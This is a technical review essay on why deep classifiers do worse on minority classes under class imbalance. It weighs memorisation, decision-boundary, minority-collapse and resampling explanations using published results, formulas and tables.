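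The memorisation view is compatible with Forouzesh and Thiran's finding that samples from the rarest classes lay no further from their class centre than samples from the largest classes. They measured training samples, which can cluster tightly even if new samples of the class fall elsewhere.

The distance is only a rough measure of the damage. It depends on the scale of the features, and Dablain and colleagues found that networks respond much more strongly to minority training samples than to majority ones, so part of the growth may reflect larger feature values. It also doesn't identify the cause. The shortage of samples is the obvious candidate, but Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, blame the network's neglect of minority classes early in training, after which large gradients push minority features across the boundary.

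Ye, Chen and colleagues' remedy imitates the drift during training. It divides each class's logit by a temperature that is higher for smaller classes, so the network has to produce larger raw logits for minority samples. The temperatures are dropped at test time, and the larger logits help offset the drift in the features. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows, in an approximate analysis of linear classifiers, that with three or more classes the method can fail under very strong imbalance for any choice of positive temperatures.

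### The few features that decide a minority class

Each feature adds one term to a class's logit, its value times its weight. Dablain and colleagues counted how many of the largest terms it took to exceed the runner-up class's whole logit. In their CIFAR-10 network, which had 64 features, two terms were enough for more than 90% of the training samples in the four smallest classes, but much less often in the largest classes. The same classes showed no such trend in a network trained on balanced data.

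The terms were also larger in the four smallest classes, where the biggest one averaged 8.3, compared with 2.6 in the other six classes and a range of 1.5 to 3.4 in the balanced network. The larger size came from the features rather than the weights, since the largest weights of the two smallest classes were only about 1.2.

The network recognises a minority class by strong responses in a few features. In the largest class, no single feature was among the strongest in more than 67% of the images. In the two smallest classes, four or five features were each among the strongest in over 90% of the images. Dablain and colleagues attribute this to the smaller variety of examples in a class of 50 images. If a new minority image triggers those features only weakly, the network can misclassify it as a majority class, whose logit adds up many moderate terms.

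They tested this by comparing the features behind correct and incorrect predictions on test data. For correct predictions, the average values of the top features were close to those in training. For incorrect ones, many of the minority classes' top features had about half their training value. The difference from training, summed over classes and features, was 2.36 for correct predictions and 12.42 for incorrect ones. Incorrect predictions mostly involved the same features, but at different strengths.

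This evidence is weaker than it looks. The network is more likely to classify a sample correctly if it resembles the training data under almost any explanation, so some difference between correct and incorrect cases is expected. Dablain and colleagues also call the incorrect cases false positives, which would normally mean samples of other classes that the network assigned to the minority class. Weak minority features would be unsurprising in such samples. But in their discussion they treat these cases as minority samples that the network missed, which would have different implications.

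*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) also locates the gap in the features that enter the last layer. It proposes a training method that creates extra minority examples as features rather than as images. This could help if the features lack variety, but the added examples still come from the same few images.

### Why the last layer overfits the minority more

A network can also overfit when its features are fixed and only the last layer is trained. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why this lowers accuracy more for the minority class. They study $n$ training samples from two classes, whose features form round clouds of equal spread around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions.

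Lyu and colleagues mainly analyse the support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that maximises the smallest training margin, $\kappa$. If a flat boundary can separate the two classes in the training data, logistic regression approaches the same solution after long training.

When the number of samples isn't much larger than the number of dimensions, such a boundary usually exists even if the clouds overlap. New samples of class $y$ then have margins that follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1 and some mean $m_y$. Training samples follow the same curve, except that everything below $\kappa$ moves up to $\kappa$. With $G$ a standard normal random number,

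$$\text{new sample: } m_y + G, \qquad \text{training sample: } \max(\kappa,\; m_y + G)$$

The classifier increases a training sample's margin by tilting slightly towards the random part of that sample's features. In thousands of dimensions, the random parts of different samples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can do this for many samples at once. The tilt doesn't help with a new sample, because the new sample's random part is different.

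Tilting makes the classifier align less closely with the true difference between the classes. If $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one, the squared lift, averaged over all training samples, is at most $(1 - a^2)\,d/n$.

The minority loses more because this average counts every sample equally. If 15% of the samples belong to the minority, lifting all of them by one unit adds 0.15 to the average, while lifting the whole majority by the same amount adds 0.85. The classifier gets the largest $\kappa$ by moving the boundary closer to the minority and lifting minority samples further. At the best offset, the total lift is the same in both classes, so the average minority sample needs 5.7 times as much lift as the average majority sample. The balance equation for confidence has the same form.

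Lyu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 samples, 4,000 dimensions, a minority share of 15% and class centres 1.75 units from the origin. More than half of the minority's curve fell below $\kappa$. Solving their equations for these settings gives the following values:

| | Minority | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean margin of new samples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Smallest training margin $\kappa$ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
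| Training samples pushed up to $\kappa$ | 61% | 18% |
| Error on training samples | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new samples | 25% | 3% |

A classifier that minimised the overall error using the exact distributions of both clouds would misclassify about 10% of the minority samples, so the class prior alone would not produce an error of 25%.

This account overlaps with the decision-boundary view. In the same calculation, moving the learned boundary to the midpoint between the classes would lower the minority error from 25% to 10% and raise the majority error from 3% to 10%. Lowering both to 4%, the minimum for these clouds, would require the true direction. The learned direction has a cosine of only 0.72 with it, and shifting the boundary cannot correct that. When the imbalance is more extreme, the effect of a shift depends on the strength of the signal, for which Lyu and colleagues distinguish three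 regimes.

They checked the predicted shape on three real datasets, using features that stayed fixed while the last layer trained:

| Data | Features | Training samples | Minority share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two types of T cell | activity of 2,000 genes | 953 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 images of deer and dogs | 512, from a pretrained ResNet-18 | 555 | 10% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 768, from the language model BERT | 6,377 | 2% |

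In all three two-class problems, two truncated normal curves fitted the training margins, and test accuracy was lower for the minority class. This support is limited because it consists of only three problems and a match between plotted curves. The theory also assumes that the features form round clouds of equal spread, which need not be true in a real network.

Overfitting also distorts predicted probabilities. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, the probabilities became less reliable as the minority share fell, even with the decision boundary in its best position. This adds to the calibration problem that limits logit adjustment.

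### When minority classes become indistinguishable

In the cases so far, the network fits its minority samples. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme failure, in which the network can no longer tell the minority classes apart even on the training data.

Neural collapse is a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in networks trained on balanced data long past the point where training accuracy nears 100%. The features of all samples in a class converge to a single point. The class averages, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as wide as possible. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

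To study the imbalanced case, Fang and colleagues keep only the last layer and treat the features of each training sample as free variables. With $C$ classes, $n_k$ samples in class $k$ and $N$ samples in all, their model minimises the average cross-entropy

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} L(h_{k,i})$$

subject to limits on the average squared length of the weight vectors and of the features:

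$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \lVert w_k \rVert^2 \le E_W, \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \lVert h_{k,i} \rVert^2 \le E_H$$

The limits stand in for weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, and keep the logits from growing without end.

Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically with two class sizes, one for majority classes and one for minority classes. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angles between the minority weight vectors shrank. At a finite ratio the angles reached zero, and the vectors had about the same length. Every minority class then gets the same logit for any input, so the network can only guess among them, a result they call minority collapse. It happens because majority samples dominate the loss, so using the limited vector length to separate the majority classes lowers the loss more than using it to separate the minority classes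 from each other.

The threshold depends on the number of classes of each kind and on the two limits. Tighter limits, which correspond to stronger weight decay, lower the threshold.

They then looked for the effect in real networks, training VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with three, five or seven majority classes out of ten. The minority weight vectors merged once the ratio was large enough, and the model predicted the ratio at which they merged well for VGG on CIFAR-10. But with seven majority classes, ResNet-18 reached full collapse at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one image in each minority class, and at 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two. These ratios are far above those of CIFAR-10-LT.

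Full collapse also rules out memorisation, because a network that gives all minority classes the same logit can't classify their training samples correctly. It therefore can't explain the accuracy gap in networks that fit all their training data, though a weaker form may contribute to it. Below the threshold, the minority weight vectors are already closer together than the majority ones, which leaves less room between minority classes.

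Another experiment by Fang and colleagues helps to separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of having few images. They gave each minority class five or six images and trained once with majority classes of the same size and once with majority classes 1,000 times larger. Test accuracy on the minority classes was lower with the larger majority classes, sometimes below 10%, so adding majority data can lower minority accuracy. Since the minority classes had at most six images, the size of the effect may not carry over to classes with 50.

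Fang and colleagues proved collapse only in the limit where the ratio goes to infinity, and left the finite threshold open. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, later derived an exact threshold for a closely related model and showed that the effect of imbalance fades as the sample size grows.

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) qualified the result in another way in *Imbalance Trouble*, by studying the limit in which the penalty on weights and features vanishes. In that limit, the logits on the training samples are the same whatever the imbalance, so minority classes stay distinguishable at any finite imbalance ratio, although the angles between them still depend on class sizes. Minority collapse therefore results from imbalance and regularisation together. In their experiments, networks approached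 this limiting geometry less closely as the imbalance grew.

Repeating minority images undoes the collapse in Fang and colleagues' model. If each image appears as many times as the imbalance ratio, the angles between all the weight vectors become equal again. In their FashionMNIST networks at a ratio of 1,000, repetition raised minority test accuracy at best from 20.3% to 57.2%, in a VGG network with five majority classes, and at worst from 5.5% to 8.1%, in a ResNet with seven. They chose the best of four repetition rates for each network, and it was never the full rate of 1,000, even though that rate balances the classes exactly. This fits the memorisation view, since repeating an image 1,000 times adds no variety.

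### Why memorising rare examples can be the right response

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often has to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

The argument assumes that data consist of many subpopulations, such as dogs of one breed photographed from behind, whose frequencies have a long tail. Many subpopulations then appear exactly once in any training set. A learner can't tell whether a single example comes from a subpopulation that will appear again or is an oddity that won't. Fitting the example helps in the first case and usually does little harm in the second.

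Feldman makes the cost of not fitting such examples precise. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, $n$ the number of training samples and $M$ the expected number of once-seen samples that the learner mislabels. Its error exceeds the best possible error by at least $\bar\alpha_1 M$, where

$$\bar\alpha_1 = \frac{E\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{E\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

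is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training samples are the only ones of their kind, and such kinds make up 1 in 20,000 samples on average. A learner that mislabels all 2,000 has at least 10 percentage points of avoidable error. If they were mostly oddities with a frequency of 1 in 10 million, the bound would be only 0.02 points. Memorising pays when the tail holds many subpopulations with frequencies around $1/n$.

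A minority class of 50 images probably consists largely of such one-off examples, while a majority class has some among many common ones. On Feldman's account, even a very good learner would have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy on the minority class, because memorising an image helps with new images that resemble it but not with kinds of example absent from training. The underlying cause of the loss is then the shortage of examples, and preventing memorisation would lower test accuracy on the minority class further.

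Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real datasets. They scored each training sample by how much more often networks label it correctly when it is in the training set than when it is left out. If networks label an image correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.75. Removing high-scoring images from the training set lowered test accuracy. They also found pairs of very similar images in which networks labelled the test image correctly because they had memorised the training image.

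Their image datasets included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in their ordinary, nearly balanced form, so the results concern rare kinds of image within classes and apply to rare classes only by extension. They also don't show that all memorisation is useful. A network can memorise the background of a truck photograph along with the truck, and Feldman's argument covers only the label the network should give to similar images.

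### Whether pretrained features shrink the gap

If the network overfits because it shapes its features around a handful of images, features learned from other data should suffer less. In the simplest case, a pretrained network's features stay fixed while a new last layer learns the imbalanced classes. These features have not adapted to the training images, so they follow the same distribution for a class's training and test images. Ye, Chen and colleagues found no feature deviation when they used features pretrained on Tiny ImageNet.

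The last layer can still overfit when the features are fixed. Lyu and colleagues used fixed pretrained features in their image and text experiments and still found the truncated curves. In their theory, the overfitting depends on the number of samples per feature dimension, which pretraining does not change. Better features can still help by placing the classes further apart, so that fewer margins fall below $\kappa$.

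Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, compared two ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Heavy fine-tuning, which updates many or all of the weights, could noticeably lower accuracy on minority classes. Lightweight fine-tuning, which adds or changes only a small number of weights, worked better.

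Their explanation closely resembles feature deviation. Heavy fine-tuning pulls together a minority class's training features but not its test features, so the two no longer follow the same distribution. Correcting for the class prior assumes that these distributions match. Pretraining therefore protects minority classes only if later training leaves most of the features unchanged.

With lightweight fine-tuning and a loss that corrects for the prior, the method reached about 80% accuracy on the many-shot classes of ImageNet-LT and a little over 70% on the few-shot classes. On Places-LT, accuracy was nearly equal across the three groups. The confusion-aware method described earlier reached 38% on the minority classes of ImageNet-LT.

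The comparison overstates how well pretraining handles imbalance, because CLIP's 400 million pictures surely include many of the objects that ImageNet-LT makes rare. A class with five training images in the benchmark may have had thousands of captioned pictures in CLIP's pretraining data. These results show that a network can learn minority classes when enough relevant data exist somewhere, as we would expect if the shortage of examples were the main problem. They are much weaker evidence about classes that are rare everywhere, such as an uncommon disease.

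In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that the pretraining data are imbalanced too and that the model carries this imbalance into the new task. They found that the inherited imbalance mattered more during fine-tuning than the imbalance of the new training set. Existing corrections such as logit adjustment dealt only with the imbalance of the new set, because its class counts don't show how often the model saw each class in pretraining.

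## Are minority samples inseparable, or only on the wrong side of the boundary?

If the hard-sample view is right, a network's outputs for minority samples overlap with its outputs for other classes, so moving the decision boundary only exchanges errors on one class for errors on another, and balanced accuracy barely changes. If the decision-boundary view is right, the outputs are separate and only the boundary is in the wrong place, so moving it should recover most of the lost accuracy.

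### Two bell curves

Suppose a classifier gives every sample a single score. Minority scores follow a bell curve centred on 1 and majority scores follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. There are 99 majority samples for every minority sample. A score of $x$ is $e^{2x}$ times as likely under the minority curve as under the majority curve, so overall accuracy is highest if the classifier predicts the minority only when $e^{2x}$ exceeds 99. That puts the boundary at 2.30, well past the centre of the minority curve. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with the centres at 3 and −3.

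| | Centres at −1 and 1 | Centres at −3 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary with the highest plain accuracy | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| Minority recall at that boundary | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| Majority recall at that boundary | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| Recall of both classes with the boundary at 0 | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.99999 |

When the curves are close together, both views are partly right. Moving the boundary to zero raises minority recall by 74 percentage points. The other 16% of minority samples have negative scores, where a majority sample is more likely than a minority one even if the classes are equally common. These samples are hard for any classifier that uses only the score.

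Among 10,000 samples, 100 of them from the minority, moving the boundary correctly classifies about 74 more minority samples but misclassifies about 1,570 more majority samples. Balanced accuracy still rises from 55% to 84% because it counts the two classes equally. If the two curves coincided, balanced accuracy would be 50% wherever the boundary was.

When the curves are far apart, imbalance lowers minority recall by about one point. This fits the network-intrusion dataset described earlier, whose well-separated classes were classified equally well at an imbalance ratio of about 100.

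The AUC does not depend on where the boundary is. With the closer curves, a random minority sample scores higher than a random majority sample 92% of the time, yet at 99:1 the classifier with the highest overall accuracy misses nine in ten minority samples.

### A taxonomy of imbalance built on the same formula

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, extend the two-curve calculation to any imbalance ratio $\eta$, any distance $\Delta$ between the centres in standard deviations, and any number $\kappa$ of training samples per feature. Their formula for minority recall is

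$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left( \frac{s}{2} - \frac{\log \eta}{s} \right), \qquad s = \Delta\sqrt{\kappa}$$

Here $s$ is the effective distance between the centres, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula gives the table's 9.7% and 98.7% for $\Delta = 2$ and $\Delta = 6$ respectively. Imbalance affects only the second term, which shrinks as the classes move apart.

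They sort imbalance into four regimes by how steeply the error rises as $\log \eta$ grows. Imbalance is normal if the slope is at most a tenth of its peak, mild up to half the peak, and extreme above that. It becomes catastrophic once $\eta$ exceeds $e^{\Delta^2\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa = 1$, that cut-off is 7.4 when $\Delta$ is 2 and about 66 million when $\Delta$ is 6, so a fixed rule such as "100:1 is severe" makes little sense.

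The details of Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué's account are less reliable than its general idea. They describe the catastrophic cut-off as the ratio beyond which the best classifier assigns every sample to the majority. But at that ratio the two terms in their formula cancel, and minority recall is 50%. Their summary table also gives average recalls of 24% to 34% in the catastrophic regime.

They also define the slope on the best classifier's overall error and state that this error rises with imbalance, but it is the balanced error that rises. With $\Delta = 2$, the overall error falls from 15.9% on balanced data to 0.95% at 99:1, because always predicting the majority class becomes a good strategy.

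The factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$ can also make the formula overestimate recall. With two samples per feature and $\Delta = 2$, the formula gives a recall of 92% on balanced data, but a classifier built from the exact curves would reach only 84%. The formula is safest at $\kappa = 1$, where the factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to the standard result for two bell curves.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué took a balanced genomic dataset and thinned one class to ratios between 1 and 100. Minority recall for logistic regression and three other simple models fell from about 75–80% to nearly zero by a ratio of 20. A random forest still correctly classified a few minority samples at a ratio of 100. Thinning a class also leaves fewer examples to learn from, although Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué say that only the class ratio changed. With 400 training samples, a ratio of 100 leaves about four from the minority.

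In the formula, imbalance only shifts the boundary. With the boundary halfway between the centres, recall is $\Phi(\Delta\sqrt{\kappa}/2)$, which does not depend on $\eta$. So even in the catastrophic regime, moving the boundary to the midpoint would restore all the recall lost to imbalance.

### When moving the boundary stops helping

A real classifier has to learn the direction that separates the classes from its training samples, and it can learn the wrong one. Lyu and colleagues asked when moving the boundary is enough despite this. They studied a support vector machine that gives the minority a wider margin than the majority, and proved that changing the ratio between the two margins shifts the boundary but leaves its direction the same.

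They then let the number of dimensions $d$ grow. The outcome depends on the squared distance $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ from each class centre to the origin, and on how many dimensions there are per minority sample, $d/n_{\min}$:

| Signal | Condition | Without a shift | With a suitable shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | $d/n_{\min}$ well below $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ | both classes' errors approach 0 | no shift needed |
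| Moderate | $d/n_{\min}$ between $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ and $\lVert \mu \rVert^4$ | minority error approaches 100%, majority error 0 | both errors approach 0 |
| Weak | $d/n_{\min}$ well above $\lVert \mu \rVert^4$ | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

In the moderate regime, minority samples are only on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier has learned a good direction, but it assigns almost every new minority sample to the majority class until the boundary is moved.

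Lyu and colleagues' simulations used 2,000 dimensions and a squared distance of roughly 10. Ignoring constant factors, the moderate regime runs from about 20 to about 200 minority samples. With fewer than about 20, shifting the boundary does not help.

In the weak regime, the classifier has too few training samples to separate the two classes, so their scores are thoroughly mixed, as the hard-sample view would predict. But the classes themselves hardly overlap. At a squared distance of 10, a classifier using the true direction would misclassify about one sample in a thousand.

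The conditions depend on the number of minority samples, not on the imbalance ratio, so adding or removing majority samples does not move a problem from one regime to another. In the taxonomy, by contrast, the ratio itself lowers minority accuracy, and shifting the boundary always repairs the loss.

At more moderate imbalance, shifting the boundary helps only partly, as in the earlier example with a 15% minority. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of samples, the error left after the best possible shift rises as the minority's share falls.

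### What logit adjustment recovers in real networks

Subtracting the log prior from a trained network's logits moves only the decision boundary, so it tests how much of the lost accuracy comes from a misplaced boundary. Menon and colleagues measured the balanced error before and after this correction, averaged over five runs. For comparison, the last row gives the errors that Cui and colleagues obtained with a network of the same depth on the full, balanced versions of the two CIFAR datasets.

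| | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 27.16% | 61.64% | 53.11% | 38.66% |
| Log prior subtracted after training | 22.60% | 58.24% | 49.66% | 33.98% |
| The same, with the best coefficient | 19.08% | 57.90% | 49.56% | 33.80% |
| Correction built into the training loss | 22.33% | 56.11% | 48.89% | 33.64% |
| Training on balanced data | 6.61% | 29.07% | – | – |

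Moving the boundary lowered the balanced error on all four datasets, so it did more than trade one class's errors for another's. But most of the error added by imbalance remained. On CIFAR-10-LT, imbalance added about 21 points of error, and the correction removed 4.6, or 8.1 with the best coefficient. On CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance added about 33 points, and the correction removed fewer than 4.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the boundary view, because the balanced datasets also have four to five times as many images. The correction would account for a larger share of the gap if the balanced dataset were the same total size as the imbalanced one.

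A better estimate of the prior also helps. *Prior2Posterior* estimates the prior from the network's own predictions and uses it to correct a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. It reports 53.24% accuracy on ImageNet-LT and 71.15% on iNaturalist 2018, or errors of about 47% and 29%, which are lower than those in the table. Its networks were trained separately from the ones in the table, so the estimate of the prior may explain only part of the difference.

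### What retraining the last layer recovers

Kang and colleagues froze a network's features and replaced only its last layer, which tests whether the features already separate the minority classes. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-LT with one network, a ResNeXt-50:

| Last layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained together with the features | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
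| Retrained on class-balanced samples | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Weight vectors partly equalised in length | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| One learned scale per class | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Nearest class average | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 47.3% |

Retraining the last layer more than tripled few-shot accuracy, while many-shot accuracy fell by only 4 points, so the features held information about the minority classes that the original last layer did not use. Methods that rescale the existing weight vectors without changing their directions did about as well as full retraining, which can change both. This suggests that the original directions were already roughly right.

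Retraining the last layer still left few-shot accuracy at less than half of many-shot accuracy. When Kang and colleagues replaced that single layer with a deeper classifier on the same features, few-shot accuracy fell from 26.8% to 24.5% with two layers and 23.7% with three. Updating the whole network on class-balanced samples also did worse than updating the last layer alone, with 46.3% overall accuracy against 49.5%. Neither a curved boundary nor more emphasis on the same few images seems to close the gap.

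iNaturalist 2018 gives a more favourable picture. A ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs had accuracies of 75.7%, 66.9% and 61.7% on the three groups. Equalising the weight vectors changed these to 71.1%, 68.9% and 69.3%. Equal accuracy is not in itself impressive, since one can tune the strength of the correction until the groups match. But overall accuracy also rose, from 65.8% to 69.3%, so on this dataset the gap between majority and minority classes was mostly a matter of displacement.

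*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* repeated the test on the CIFAR datasets at an imbalance ratio of 100, where a balanced reference is available. It also combined retraining with Balanced Softmax, which puts the prior into the loss:

| | CIFAR-10-LT, smallest classes | CIFAR-10-LT, all | CIFAR-100-LT, few-shot | CIFAR-100-LT, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
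| Cross-entropy | 53.4% | 71.3% | 9.9% | 37.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 62.2% | 74.4% | 14.8% | 39.6% |
| Balanced Softmax | 64.3% | 75.7% | 19.9% | 40.7% |
| Balanced Softmax, last layer retrained | 70.2% | 77.8% | 25.1% | 41.1% |

Cui and colleagues' network reached about 93% accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 and 71% on balanced CIFAR-100. The best combination here recovers roughly 30% of the overall accuracy loss on CIFAR-10-LT and 11% on CIFAR-100-LT, in line with the results for logit adjustment.

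The last step, retraining after Balanced Softmax, mostly traded many-shot accuracy for few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT. Few-shot accuracy rose by 5.2 points, many-shot accuracy fell by 4.7, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.3. On ImageNet-LT, the same step raised few-shot accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered overall accuracy. Once a network has a reasonable boundary, moving it further gives the results we would expect if the outputs of different classes really overlap.

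But the photographs themselves overlap far less than this, since a network trained on balanced data classifies 93% of the same CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The overlap is in what the network has learned from a few images, and it affects new images more than training images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* describes this mismatch.

### Whether resampling improves the ranking or only moves the threshold

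Resampling, which gives minority samples more influence during training, offers another test. If it helps a model separate the classes, the AUC should rise. If it only moves the boundary, recall should rise while the AUC stays the same, and choosing a different threshold would have worked just as well.

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, used the control that the CIFAR comparison lacks, though they tested decision trees, not networks. On 26 datasets, they kept the number of training samples fixed and varied the minority's share from 2% to 95%, without repeating any sample. They corrected the trees' probabilities for the changed class proportions. The natural proportions generally gave a low error rate, but balanced classes did well on AUC.

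This result does not show that resampling helps, because a balanced training set contains more real minority samples than a natural one of the same size. One of the datasets has 20,000 images of letters, of which 3.9% show the letter A. Its training sets had about 585 samples, so the natural mix included about 23 As and the balanced one about 290. The trees ranked samples better because they were trained on more real samples of the rare class.

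Resampling methods usually have no new minority samples to add. Random oversampling repeats the existing ones. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, creates artificial ones by placing each new point at random on the line between a minority sample and one of its nearest minority neighbours. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for SMOTE and its variants on tabular data. In papers that proposed a new variant, the variant beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies, several of them on clinical prediction, found that the gains shrink when the underlying model is strong and its threshold is tuned.

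Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test data. Artificial training points can then lie between a training sample and a test sample, which makes the test too easy. Some of the reported gains are probably due to this mistake.

*Tipping the Balance* (2026) gives more direct evidence on ranking. It re-ran a range of published clinical prediction tasks with several kinds of model. Resampling changed the AUC negligibly at best and sometimes lowered it, and it often made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Tuning the threshold of a well-calibrated model could achieve many of the gains in sensitivity (recall) that people credit to resampling.

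The two bell curves show how rebalancing distorts the predicted probabilities. A score of 0 is equally likely under both curves, so when the classes are split 99:1, a patient with that score has a true risk of 1%. A model trained on rebalanced data would put the risk at 50%. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a doctor who relied on the 50% figure would greatly overestimate this patient's risk.

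The evidence is not unanimous. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested ensembles of decision trees on data with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70 and concluded that SMOTE typically improved discrimination enough to outweigh a small loss of calibration. Undersampling did much more damage, especially at high ratios, where it leaves very little data. The paper also found that the usual correction for a changed prior repairs the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial points change the minority class's distribution as well as its frequency. SMOTE therefore does more than shift the boundary, so it could help or hurt how well the classifier ranks samples.

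Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where the model does not learn its own features. In a neural network, resampling can also change the features. Buda and colleagues improved AUC by oversampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and those gains can't come from a shifted decision threshold because AUC doesn't depend on one. On larger datasets, Kang and colleagues' results suggest that resampling can make the features worse.

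These results weaken the hard-sample view but don't refute it. If minority classes lose accuracy because training gives too little weight to hard samples, increasing that weight should improve the ranking. On tabular data it usually doesn't. But an AUC that resampling doesn't change can be high or low, and a low one is what one would expect if the classes overlap in the available features.

*Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests weighting by hardness directly in a two-dimensional simulation with 200 minority samples and 100,000 majority samples, which is plenty to learn a straight boundary. Each class has two clusters, round for the majority and elongated for the minority. A linear classifier learned the same boundary with focal loss as with cross-entropy, so down-weighting easy samples did not change how it ranked the samples.

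Alpha loss gives more weight to badly classified samples when its parameter $\alpha$ is below 1. As Jin and colleagues lowered $\alpha$, the boundary tilted to account for the minority's shape, and the AUC peaked at about $\alpha = 0.4$. They also prove that when each class is a single bell-shaped cluster and the imbalance is extreme, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the highest AUC of any linear classifier. Cross-entropy does worse because, when the minority is very rare, the direction it learns depends on the spread of the majority samples but not the minority samples. Shifting the boundary afterwards cannot correct its direction, even with unlimited data.

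## Does rarity make a class hard, or are some classes hard anyway?

Networks usually have low confidence in minority samples, meaning they give the correct class a low probability, and they misclassify many of these samples. The hard-sample view attributes the errors to the low confidence. But rarity could cause both, in which case a class's confidence would add little to what its size already predicts. Confidence and accuracy could also be nearly the same measurement. In a two-class problem, a network classifies a sample correctly exactly when its confidence exceeds 0.5, so a class whose test samples mostly fall below 0.5 has low accuracy by definition. With ten classes the link is looser, but a confidence above 0.5 still guarantees a correct prediction and one below 0.1 guarantees an error.

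Researchers can separate hardness from rarity by looking for hard classes in data where every class has the same size, or by making a class rare while leaving it otherwise unchanged.

### Hard classes in balanced data

Pukowski and Osmani trained five ResNet-18 networks on each of the balanced CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, recall averaged 95% but was only 89% for cats. On CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 training images, recall was 95% for motorcycles and 51% for boys. CIFAR-100 also has classes for babies, girls, men and women, and its images are only 32 pixels wide, which helps explain why boys are hard to classify.

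The gaps on ImageNet are even wider. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, found that a ResNet-50 recognised every test image of an ostrich but only 16% of the images labelled "screen". They ranked the classes by the accuracy of a reference network, split them into thirds and compared other networks on the same groups:

| Dataset and network | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | Worst class |
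| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (reference) | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 16% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 (reference) | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 89.8% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51% |

Ranking classes by test accuracy exaggerates the gap for the reference network, because some classes fall in the hardest third through bad luck on their 50 test images. But ViT-B, which has a quite different design, still has a gap of more than 26 points between the same groups, so most of the difference comes from the classes themselves.

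More images may not help some of these classes. ImageNet has separate classes for screens and monitors, and many photographs would fit either label. *Classes Are Not Equal* gives velvet as another example, because velvet appears in bags and in clothes for people and pets. The easy classes, such as ostriches and macaws, mostly appear in simple scenes.

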